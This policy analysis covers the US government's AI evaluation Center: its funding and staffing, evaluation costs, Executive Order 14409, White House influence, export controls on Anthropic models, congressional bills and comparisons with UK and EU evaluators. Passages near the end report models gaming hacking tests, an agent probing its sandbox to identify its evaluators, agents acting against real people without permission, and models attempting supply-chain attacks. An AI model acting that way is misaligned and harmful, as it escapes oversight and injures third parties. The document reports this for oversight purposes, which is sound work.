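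Senate appropriators published their draft on 12 November (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST in general terms. Congress had until 11 December to finish the 2027 bills or extend temporary funding, so in early December the Center's $27 million was still a request. Under temporary funding, agencies usually continue at the previous year's rate and cannot start new programs, which would also delay any hiring.

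### How many people NIST has

NIST's budget tables list 93 AI positions in 2026, but these include the Information Technology Laboratory's AI staff as well as the Center's. Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as the Center.

NIST proposes to add 34 positions with an average salary of about $146,000, or about $200,000 a year with benefits. At that rate, the Center's regular $10 million would pay for at most 50 people, with nothing left for computers or contractors. If the Center spent a third of that money on staff, roughly the share NIST proposes for the new funds, it could pay for about 16. These are rough estimates, and the actual number could be higher because the loan and people borrowed from other agencies would add to it.

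NIST as a whole has been shrinking. Its main research account fell from 2,675 positions in 2025 to 2,450 in 2026, with most of the loss in basic measurement science. In early 2025 the press reported that NIST might dismiss about 500 probationary employees (people recently hired or promoted). It dismissed about 70 that March, and other employees accepted government-wide offers to resign or retire early. The Associated Press also reports departures from the Center but doesn't give a number. Two of the Center's directors left in 2026.

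NIST also had trouble using the money it had. In fiscal 2025 it received $51 million for AI but committed only $38 million. It had 81 AI positions but the equivalent of only 67 full-time workers, which suggests that many positions were vacant for at least part of the year. A government-wide hiring freeze that began in January 2025 probably explains part of the shortfall. More funding would do the Center little good if it couldn't fill its positions. NIST planned to commit $70 million in 2026, $14 million more than that year's appropriation, presumably using the money left unspent in 2025.

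The Center may also lose three senior officials to the White House under a plan CNA reported in October. They might keep working on evaluations there, but losing people this experienced would be significant for such a small organization.

### Pay and tours of duty

The 34 proposed positions include five AI evaluation scientists, five AI research scientists and two senior specialists in offensive hacking. Most of the technical staff would earn either $143,913 or $169,279. In 2025 Anthropic commonly advertised research engineering jobs at salaries above $300,000, excluding company shares. A specialist who left such a job for the Center could expect to lose roughly half their salary. NIST could pay some people more than it has budgeted, but federal law caps most career salaries at a little under $200,000.

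Michael Kratsios told the July hearing that the Center "can certainly benefit from more resources". He said it was hard to recruit for government and even harder to recruit evaluators, who could easily earn more in the private sector. He proposed "tours of duty", in which talented people join the government for a limited time. NIST can already borrow staff from universities and some nonprofits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, normally for up to two years.

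Short tours can bring in people who recently worked at a frontier developer and know methods that a career civil servant may never have seen. Many people would accept lower pay for two years but not for a whole career. However, if all 34 new employees came for two years, NIST would have to replace 17 of them every year, and security clearances can take months. An evaluator who plans to return to industry also has a reason to avoid offending a future employer.

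The 2027 request might make NIST less attractive to researchers. Under a new government-wide policy, agencies could not use federal money for journal subscriptions, or to publish research unless a law specifically required it or a federal agency had approved it in advance. The chance to publish is one of the few benefits a government laboratory can offer that a secretive company often can't.

### The buildings

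In 2023 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reported that NIST's buildings had badly deteriorated. Researchers dealt with leaks, power failures and unstable temperatures, and estimated that poor facilities reduced their productivity by 10% to 40%. The Academies recommended spending $120–150 million a year on repairs and maintenance and another $300–400 million a year on construction and major renovation, for at least 12 years.

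Congress has since met part of the recommendation. It raised funding for repairs and maintenance from $88 million in 2025 to $128 million in 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee had proposed the same increase, which would benefit NIST's main campus in Gaithersburg, Maryland, among other sites. The 2026 construction account totaled $386 million, about three times the funding for NIST's own repairs, because it included $258 million in earmarks for outside projects. The President's request would return repair funding to its 2025 level.

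The condition of NIST's laboratories matters less to the Center than to most of NIST. A leaking roof can ruin a delicate physics experiment, but the Center mostly tests models on cloud computers. The laboratories would matter more if NIST ran its own biological uplift studies. Repairs also compete with AI work for money.

### What a serious evaluation costs

Running a standard benchmark is cheap. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), by Kapoor and colleagues, a group led from Princeton University, describes 21,730 attempts by AI agents at tasks from nine benchmarks. The attempts cost about $40,000 in total, or less than $2 each. If the Center ran a new model and three older ones ten times on each of its 285 hacking tasks, the 11,400 attempts would cost about $23,000 at $2 each.

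A serious evaluation costs much more, because the agents need larger allowances and experts have to improve the setup and read the records. A rough estimate might look like this:

- **Computing:** 11,400 attempts at $50 each, to let the agents work for much longer, cost $570,000.
- **Staff:** 15 people working for eight weeks, at NIST's cost of about $200,000 per person per year, cost $460,000.
- **Outside specialists:** 500 hours at $150 an hour cost $75,000.

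The evaluation would cost about $1.1 million. An uplift study would add about $1.2 million before laboratory space and materials, with $240,000 to pay 200 novices $30 an hour for 40 hours each and another $1 million for ten staff for six months. Together, the evaluation and the uplift study would cost about $2.3 million.

The $50 per attempt is the least certain number. If the agents needed $500 per attempt to show their full ability, computing alone would cost $5.7 million, more than half of the Center's regular annual budget. A developer might provide free computing time, which would help a great deal but make the Center more dependent on the company it was testing.

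The Center's record provides a check on the estimate. Between October 2023 and May 2026, the Center had about $26 million in regular funding, and by the end of that period it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Even if it had spent all of that money on evaluations, it would have spent an average of at most $650,000 on each, and it also wrote guidance and helped develop standards. So either most of its evaluations were smaller than the one in the estimate, or developers and other agencies covered part of the cost.

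The next table shows how many evaluations each budget could pay for if the Center did nothing else.

| Annual budget | Serious evaluations at $1.1 million | Evaluations with an uplift study at $2.3 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10 million (regular funding in 2026) | 9 | 4 |
| $15 million (with the loan) | 13 | 6 |
| $20 million (Obernolte's bill) | 18 | 8 |
| $27 million (President's request) | 24 | 11 |
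| $100 million (Obernolte's estimate of the need) | 90 | 43 |

If five American developers each released three important models a year, the Center would need to test those 15 models plus the best Chinese ones. On these assumptions, its 2026 funding would not cover even the ordinary evaluations. The President's request probably would, but it would leave little for uplift studies. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with $20 million the Center could do something similar to its present work, but "a little bit better, and a little bit more".

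With the extra $16 million, NIST plans to publish only eight reports on frontier models in 2027 and 12 a year by 2029. Without the money, it plans to publish four in 2027. That is $4 million for each additional report in the first year, although the money would also pay for tests that the public never sees. These targets may mean little, because the Associated Press reported in November that the Center had stopped publishing its research.

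Obernolte's $100 million would easily cover a thorough program, but the Center couldn't spend it quickly. A third of it would pay for more than 160 staff, while NIST's entire AI program would have 127 positions under the President's request. A gradual increase over several years seems more realistic, especially given how much AI money NIST left uncommitted in 2025.

### How good the Center's staff are

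Transformer reports that many people consider the Center's technical staff among the strongest in Washington. The Center's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, formerly led model alignment work at OpenAI. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supports AI safety work, so the publication is probably sympathetic to the Center. But its article is critical of the Center's influence and funding, which makes the praise for the staff more credible. The Center's detailed reports on o1 and the Chinese models also show that it can run careful tests and explain the tests' limits.

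Reputation is weak evidence of what a team can find. The same article notes that OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered and none that the Center discovered. The Center may have found some that it reported privately, or that the companies couldn't publish because the tests were classified. It may also have found fewer because it has fewer people. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, but all of them are consistent with the Center's staff being as skilled as their British counterparts.

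A few excellent people can design a good test, but they can't cover biology, hacking and AI development for several new models at once. They are also hard to replace. If the Center's only expert on a type of attack left for industry, the Center could lose its ability to test for that attack.

### What NIST's work on cryptography shows

NIST recently responded quickly to a difficult technical question about AI-generated research. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers presenting an internal Claude model's results on *lattice cryptography*. This type of encryption relies on mathematical problems about grids of points in many dimensions and should resist attacks by quantum computers. One paper describes a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems. Two NIST encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on related problems, so a strong enough attack could have made both standards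 unsafe.

Three days later, NIST said in *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. NIST was judging its own work, but an outside panel of cryptographers also found that the attack does not break the two standards. The panel expects the attack to improve.

NIST could respond so quickly because it has worked on cryptography for about half a century. It published a national encryption standard in 1977, and in 2016 it began a public competition to choose methods that would resist quantum computers. Its staff spent years studying attacks on lattice methods before they approved any. NIST's cybersecurity and privacy program, which covers much more than cryptography, has 199 positions and $88 million in 2026. The Center is three years old and belongs to a smaller AI program.

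This is good evidence that NIST can build deep expertise when it has stable funding and decades to do it, but weak evidence about the Center's ability to test models. Anthropic had published the attack, and computers had checked the proofs. Cryptographers had to work out whether a known result applied to a known standard, and specialists around the world could check their answer. When the Center tests a new model, its staff have to find any dangerous abilities themselves, often within a few weeks, in a system that few outsiders can study. If they miss one, there may be no sign of the mistake until somebody misuses the model.

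## Who decides, who is told, and how independent the testing is

The Center cannot order anyone to act on its test results. In June 2026, President Trump also gave the main role in deciding which models deserve government scrutiny to the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect military and intelligence networks.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

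Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, he had called off an earlier signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a five-step process.

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack, with a threshold score. They consult White House officials and the director of NIST.
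2. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The threshold is secret, so the developer may have no other way to find out.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director (a White House official who coordinates cybersecurity policy), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others at the Pentagon.
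4. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order never mentions the Center. NIST's director has a consulting role in the first step, but the NSA isn't required to consult the director in the third.

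The order is slightly unclear about who sets the threshold. It requires several agencies to "determine the threshold" and then gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director. The National Law Review describes the director's job as deciding whether a model meets the threshold. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu reads the order as letting the director both set the standard and judge models against it.

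Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to a group of banks on 31 October and to the public in December. The government could start testing as early as 1 October, 30 days before the banks receive the model. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still be within the order's terms. It could also offer nothing, because every step that involves a developer is voluntary.

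Under the order, the section on frontier models cannot be read to authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This protects developers less than it seems to, because it limits only what agencies can do under that section and leaves their other legal powers intact. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to take two of Anthropic's models off the market.

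The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to join, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short. The criteria are narrow in that they exclude a model that is poor at hacking but could help a novice grow a pathogen. The Center can still test such a model under its own agreements with developers.

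### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework for steps two to five. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that a White House official said on 3 August that the framework was complete, but would not say what was in it. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and the official said the government had no need to "broadcast" everything unclassified.

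Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people whom officials briefed at the White House the next day. According to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended the briefing. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either condition. During the review, the model would sit in a high-security environment, where only some employees could use it and a detailed log would record who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would review the models. They encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, which lets reviewers test something close to the public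 version but leaves the developer less time to fix problems.

The framework excludes open-weight models. This is an odd gap, because developers can't withdraw an open model if a problem turns up later. The best defense is that open models have usually been months behind closed ones, so the government will often have seen the same abilities before, but this defense fails if an open model ever overtakes the closed ones.

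In September, Axios reported that officials had not let companies scan or photograph the framework's final text, so companies were relying largely on memory. Its sources still didn't know how to submit a model or who would review it. They also said the framework had no process for reporting incidents to the public, although OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face weeks before officials finished the framework.

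On 10 September, CBS News found no sign that the White House planned to publish the framework. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model and called the review "productive". But neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results, or even disclose that a review took place, so customers can't tell whether the government has examined a model.

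The secrecy drew criticism from people who otherwise disagree about AI policy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that the country can't have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes heavy regulation, as saying that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime". It also reports a worry that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a process they knew so little about.

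The White House has since added a second voluntary arrangement, a one-page accord it signed with six companies on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarizes the accord, in which the companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, and outside audits. The Associated Press reported in November that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor compliance. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire the outside auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

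### Changes at the Center in 2026

The White House gained influence over the Center during the same months. Some of these events are well established, but the evidence for others comes from anonymous sources.

| 2026 | Event | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April | The White House removes Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as the Center's director | Transformer and others report the removal as fact; the motive comes from unnamed officials |
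| June | Officials tell the Center to stop publishing its assessments of models | Unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal |
| October | The White House plans to move three senior Center officials to its own staff | An unnamed White House official |
| By early November | Burns's successor has resigned, and the head of NIST is acting director | The Associated Press reports both as fact |
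| November | Center officials have been asked to report informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials |

Some officials thought the White House removed Burns because of its feud with Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times republished. It is fair to ask whether a director who has just left a company can test its models independently, but the government would have known where Burns had worked before it hired him.

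According to the same article, Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, was among the officials who ordered the halt in June, and it was to last while agencies carried out the new executive order. The White House's on-the-record statement neither confirmed nor denied this. Spokeswoman Liz Huston said that "numerous agencies" were contributing to Trump's AI agenda and that the whole administration was working closely together.

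The Associated Press reported in November that the Center had stopped publishing its research. Congress had started asking why in August. A short pause would have been reasonable while agencies worked out what the order made secret, but the White House had also said in August that the framework was complete.

The halt was only partial. Although the June instruction concerned assessments of models, the Center released two in July, on the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. It also kept issuing guidance on methods, including the 24 November draft on uplift studies. Companies can therefore use the Center's guidance to run good tests, but they may never see its own test results for a model they want to buy.

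White House and Commerce Department officials gave different explanations for the planned move to the White House. According to CNA, which relayed a report by The Information, a White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said that about six months earlier, Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to help manage the Center. The three Center officials were to report to Cairncross and Kratsios.

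Cairncross then lost his job on 19 November. A person familiar with the decision told the Wall Street Journal that Cairncross lacked the credentials, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is filling in until the Senate votes on a permanent successor. If the October plan went ahead, the Center's senior staff now answer partly to the head of the intelligence agencies.

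None of these accounts describes anyone changing a test result. Critics who spoke to the Associated Press worry that the White House could alter or play down findings to please the industry. Others told the AP that working closer to the president might bring the Center more attention and money. Staff close to the president may be able to get a dangerous model delayed, but they may also find it harder to publish a result that embarrasses him. Outsiders could judge that risk better if the Center were publishing results.

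### The export controls on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the government had to decide quickly whether a model was too dangerous to sell. The episode is the best available test of whether the Center's evaluations affect such decisions.

Anthropic had two new models. Mythos 5 was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable 5 was a version for the general public with extra safeguards. Officials were already uneasy about Anthropic. On 2 June, it had added 150 organizations to the program that gave selected partners an earlier Mythos model. This helped move Anthropic toward a conflict with the White House, according to a Washington Post report summarized in Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*. Anthropic released Fable 5 about a week after the expansion.

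Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners, then told the government it had found a jailbreak for Fable. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) describes what followed, citing unnamed officials. The White House consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof". Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to withdraw the model voluntarily. Amodei asked for more time and information.

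On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* points out that governments had long restricted software exports. The order was new because it took rules written for the transfer of a particular item and applied them to an online service that anyone could use at any time.

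*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government was concerned that the jailbreak gave Fable's users abilities like those of Mythos. Anthropic called the jailbreaks "simple" and said that other public models had similar weaknesses. An evaluator could have investigated this factual dispute by giving the same hacking tasks to the jailbroken Fable, Mythos and several rival models. If Fable had solved 60% of the tasks, Mythos 62% and the best rival 30%, the government would have had a strong case. If Fable and the best rival had both solved 30%, removing Fable would have protected almost nobody.

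The Center was well placed to run that comparison. Transformer reports that the Center seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and that Chris Fall, then head of the Center, either briefed officials on the model's capabilities or was briefed himself. But the evaluations seem to have had little effect on the decision, which Transformer attributes to a struggle among people close to the president. The government has not published the Center's results, so outsiders cannot check whether they supported Amazon or Anthropic.

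The Center apparently mattered more when the government lifted the controls. Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models* says the Center tested Anthropic's new classifiers, software that spots and blocks harmful requests, before the company used them. The government restored selected American organizations' access to Mythos 5 in late June and removed the controls on both models on 30 June.

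In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and tell the government about malicious activity, according to Lutnick's letter, quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. The company also said it would give the government access to models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*. Lutnick wrote publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Four weeks earlier, Trump had signed an order that said it was not intended to create a system of approvals.

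OpenAI had a similar experience without a formal order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports, citing a source, that in June the White House offices of Cairncross and Kratsios asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI complied, then released the model widely on 9 July. Altman said he supported extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

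Technical evidence influenced the decision about Fable, since Amazon's finding prompted it and the NSA examined that finding. But the finding came from a company, and the government kept its own check secret. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, called the outcome good news but warned of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Developers could learn from the episode that the government can block a release, but not which test result would lead it to do so.

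### Security agencies or a civilian body

Security agencies may know things about hacking that civilian evaluators don't. The NSA can compare a model's abilities with those of foreign hackers it has watched for years. It can also build tests from unpublished software flaws. A model is less likely to have seen such tests in training, and they are closer to real attacks than puzzles from hacking competitions are.

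Some results also ought to stay secret. If the government announced that a certain public model was unusually good at breaking into water systems, it would be telling potential attackers which model to use. The case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions, the methods that worked and any unrepaired flaws, and much weaker for the rules on how a developer submits a model. Evaluators can still publish something useful about a dangerous ability. The Center's July report on Kimi K3, for example, gave scores for hacking without explaining how to repeat the attacks.

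The argument from expertise also applies to only part of the testing, because the NSA specializes in communications and computer security, while the Center also looks at biological and chemical weapons. NSA specialists have already helped interpret the Center's test of o1. A civilian body could lead the testing and draw on classified knowledge when necessary, if it had enough staff with security clearances.

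The security agencies have a conflict of interest too. Three days after signing the order, Trump told them in a separate memorandum to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. An agency that wants to use a powerful hacking model may be slow to conclude that nobody should have it. The Commerce Department has a similar conflict because its main purpose is to promote economic growth, and a strict evaluation could hurt an important American company.

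Liu mainly objects to the same official setting the standard and applying it. Suppose the NSA sets its threshold at 60 points and a new model scores 55, but a better test setup might have produced a score of 70. If the agency published the test and the score, an outside researcher might find the mistake in a week, whereas in a classified process it could last until somebody used the model in an attack.

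In Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, says that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". But a civilian agency can also keep its work secret. The Center was part of the Commerce Department, a civilian agency, when officials told it to stop publishing.

The last argument for the Center is that developers trust it. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with it since 2024, and in June 2026 OpenAI asked the government to give the Center more money and responsibility. Trust is valuable while testing is voluntary, because a developer that fears the evaluator can refuse to take part. But developers may also prefer the Center because it has no power to delay them, so their support is better evidence that it is easy to work with than that its tests are tough.

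### What Congress could change

Three proposals in Congress would create very different powers. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a fourth option, which the administration might be able to adopt without a new law.

| Proposal | Who would examine models | What developers would have to do | Who could hold back a release | Latest known status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act | The Center | Nothing new | Nobody | House science committee approved it on 25 June 2026 |
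| Great American AI Act (draft) | Private auditors licensed by the Center | Hire a licensed auditor | Nobody; the auditor's advice is not binding | Not introduced as of July 2026 |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, under rules written by the Commerce Department | Submit models before release | The government, through the NSA's recommendations | Introduced on 10 November 2026; with two House committees |
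| Federation of American Scientists' proposal | Government-funded research centers, for the agencies that decide | Nothing new | Nobody | A proposal published on 9 October 2026 |

Representative Jay Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would give the Center a basis in law, making it harder for an administration to abolish it by announcement. It would also rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call reports that the committee vote was unanimous. The bill caps the number of "critical technical experts" the Center can hire. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the cap but withdrew it because the right number wasn't yet clear. The bill calls for a study of whether to move the Center out of NIST and give it more authority. Until Congress acted on that study, officials could ignore the Center's findings as easily as they do now.

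The draft Great American AI Act, which Obernolte wrote with Trahan, would move the Center out of NIST but keep it within the Commerce Department, where it would license and oversee private organizations that audit models. A developer could reject everything its auditor recommended, but a rejected warning would be awkward to explain after an accident and might count against the developer in a negligence lawsuit. The draft ran into trouble because it would preempt state laws, and its sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately.

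Only the American AI Security Act would create a mandatory review with the power to delay a release. Its sponsors are Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before releasing them or a substantially modified version. The NSA would check whether a model poses serious cyber threats or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, so the review would be broader than the one in Trump's order. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and a developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations.

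If the government missed its deadline, however, the developer could release the model. This would protect companies from indefinite delay, but whether the NSA finished its reviews in time would depend on staffing. With 15 models a year and 60 days for each, it would have two or three under review at any time. If it had specialists for only one, most models could reach the public without a finished review. The bill would also strengthen the NSA's position as both examiner and judge.

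Liu's proposal addresses that weakness. The Pentagon would name outside assessors from the federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which do technical work for the government under long-term agreements. These centers already have secure buildings and qualified staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would separately publish the criteria for becoming a "trusted partner", so that a bank or a power company could see why the government had turned it down.

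The assessors would be more independent of the developers than of the government, because the Pentagon would choose them and already pays for much of their work. An assessor that often contradicted the NSA might worry about its next contract. Its second opinion would still be better than none, particularly if Congress received the report directly. The extra step would take time, and the review lasts only 30 days.

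The Fable episode shows how much the choice matters. Under H.R. 9363, the Commerce Department could have acted as it did. A licensed auditor might have found the jailbreak before the release, but Anthropic could have ignored the finding. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would have had at least a month to look for the jailbreak, and Anthropic would have had to follow the agency's recommendations before any customer used the model.

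The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any of these bills that has not become law by then will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

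## Evaluators in Britain, the European Union and the private sector

Britain's government evaluator has several times the Center's money and staff, and the European Union's evaluator has legal powers the Center lacks. Since October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have arranged for private evaluators to work inside their offices. The row for METR covers only the team it has placed at Anthropic.

| Body | Money | Staff | Computing | Access to unreleased models | Legal power over developers | Published results |
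| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Center | $10 million a year, plus about $5 million from a loan (2026) | Less than a third of UK AISI's (2026) | Cloud servers | Voluntary agreements | None | A handful of reports; officials ordered a halt in June 2026 |
| UK AISI | £66 million a year (mid-2026) | Over 100 technical staff (mid-2026) | Priority access to public computers worth over £1.5 billion (mid-2026) | Voluntary agreements | None | A report covering over 30 models (December 2025) and frequent findings in 2026 |
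| EU AI Office | About €9 million for outside technical help, over several years (2025) | Over 125 of all kinds (2025) | Can test through a developer's own interface | No general right to test before release | Can demand access, restrict a model and fine its developer (since August 2026) | No duty to publish test results |
| METR at Anthropic | Donations, none from AI companies (2026) | Six (October 2026) | Anthropic's hardware and systems | Much like an employee's | None | Can publish without approval, apart from redactions |

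### Money and staff at UK AISI

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Two published comparisons with the Center seem to conflict. The Associated Press puts UK AISI's budget at about eight times the Center's, while Transformer puts its funding at almost six times the Center's.

The AP appears to count only the $10 million from Congress as American funding, while Transformer's total of $15 million appears to include half of the Center's loan. At $1.33 to the pound, the £66 million a year that UK AISI reports is about $88 million, which is 5.9 times Transformer's figure and 8.8 times the AP's. The second ratio is closer to nine than to eight, so the AP may have rounded or used another exchange rate. The AP's total is the better guide to the Center's lasting resources because the loan is temporary.

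Both ratios include spending on more than tests. UK AISI also funds research on making AI safer, including more than £15 million in grants to outsiders, so the gap in testing budgets is probably narrower than the gap in total budgets. Because UK AISI has more than three times the Center's staff, its budget per person, which covers computing and outside specialists as well as salaries, is at most about twice the Center's.

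UK AISI reported on its blog that it added 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024. Its technical team had more than 30 people by May 2024 and more than 100 by mid-2026. Several of its leaders came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Britain's experience suggests that a government with enough funding can build a team of this size in under three years, so the Center's request for 34 more positions looks achievable.

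Higher pay probably doesn't explain the difference. UK AISI's job advertisements in 2025 offered technical staff roughly £65,000 to £145,000 a year, including a special allowance on top of the civil service salary. The top figure is about $193,000, close to the legal limit on most American federal salaries. The institute describes itself to recruits as a startup inside government and can offer them a large technical team to join. Fewer frontier developers also compete for them in London than in San Francisco.

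The £1.5 billion for computing is the value of national computing programs to which UK AISI has priority access but which other researchers also use. The machines are useful for running open-weight models and for the institute's own research. They help less with closed American models, for which the institute still depends on the developers to supply enough computing time.

UK AISI has no power to make a developer hand over a model or delay a release, but it has influence within the British government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. Critics of the Center's informal reporting line to the White House could reasonably worry about these connections too. But UK AISI kept publishing throughout 2026, so outsiders can at least check whether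 it reports results that developers or ministers might dislike.

### What UK AISI found in 2026

The clearest sign of the institute's usefulness is the list of vulnerabilities that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents credit it with finding. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) also credits the Center with discovering two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. The Center's staff first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, then found that they were dangerous when combined with agent hijacking. The complete attack worked about half the time. So the Center's specialists can find serious problems when they get early access and enough time, even if no recent documents credit them.

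techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes UK AISI's analysis of more than 30 models tested since November 2023. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the institute found that models were helping people without expertise succeed at laboratory work they could not have done before. The length of some hacking tasks that models could complete alone was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026, UK AISI reported that this length was doubling faster.

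A second government evaluator is useful partly because it can disagree with the first, which makes policymakers less likely to put too much confidence in a single estimate. The Center estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier overall, and found it particularly weak at hacking. UK AISI tested V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on hacking alone, and judged them similar to closed models released four to seven months earlier. If V4 Pro is particularly weak at hacking, its lag there should be longer than its overall lag, so the two bodies' tests probably measure somewhat different things.

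The institute has also found problems with the tests themselves. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in every one of its hacking evaluations. If a model gets an answer by exploiting a mistake in the test, its score is weak evidence of whether it could carry out the real attack. In another experiment, an agent in a supposedly sealed test environment worked out the institute's name, the identity of a person running it and a timeline of some of the institute's research.

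UK AISI also had an accident in 2026, when AI agents in a routine hacking evaluation took sustained action against real people and organizations without permission. The institute disclosed the incident and changed its security. In October it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a *supply-chain attack*, or tampering with software or services that other people rely on. It also found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often in simulations than the company's earlier models.

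This suggests that a large, well-funded evaluator is not automatically safe. It also raises the cost of testing, because evaluators need secure environments and people to watch the agents. The Center would have to pay for both from a much smaller budget.

### The EU AI Office's powers and contractors

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, had more than 125 staff in 2025. They included lawyers, economists and administrators, and only one of the office's original five units dealt specifically with AI safety. The office also supports European AI research and helps national authorities apply the AI Act. The number of people available to test a frontier model must therefore be far below 125.

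The office makes up for this partly with legal power. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models. If the documents don't show whether a developer is complying with the act, the office can evaluate the model through the developer's interface or with access to the source code. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, for instance after a warning from the act's panel of independent scientists.

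If an evaluation reveals a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of worldwide revenue, which would be €600 million for a company with revenue of €20 billion. The same company would face no fine for refusing access to the Center or UK AISI.

These powers are weaker before a release. A developer that signed the EU's Code of Practice reports to the office on a new model's risks, but the office has no general right to keep the model off the market until testing is finished. The office would usually have to act after people had started using the model, which is too late if the model is open-weight.

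The AI Act allows the Commission to appoint outside experts to evaluate models on its behalf. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, covering risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. That sum is spread over several years and is about what the Center gets from Congress in one year. Contractors can supply a biologist or a hacking specialist for a few months, whereas recruiting a permanent official can take most of a year. But the office needs its own experts to judge the contractors' work, and a firm that also tests models for developers may not want to upset those clients.

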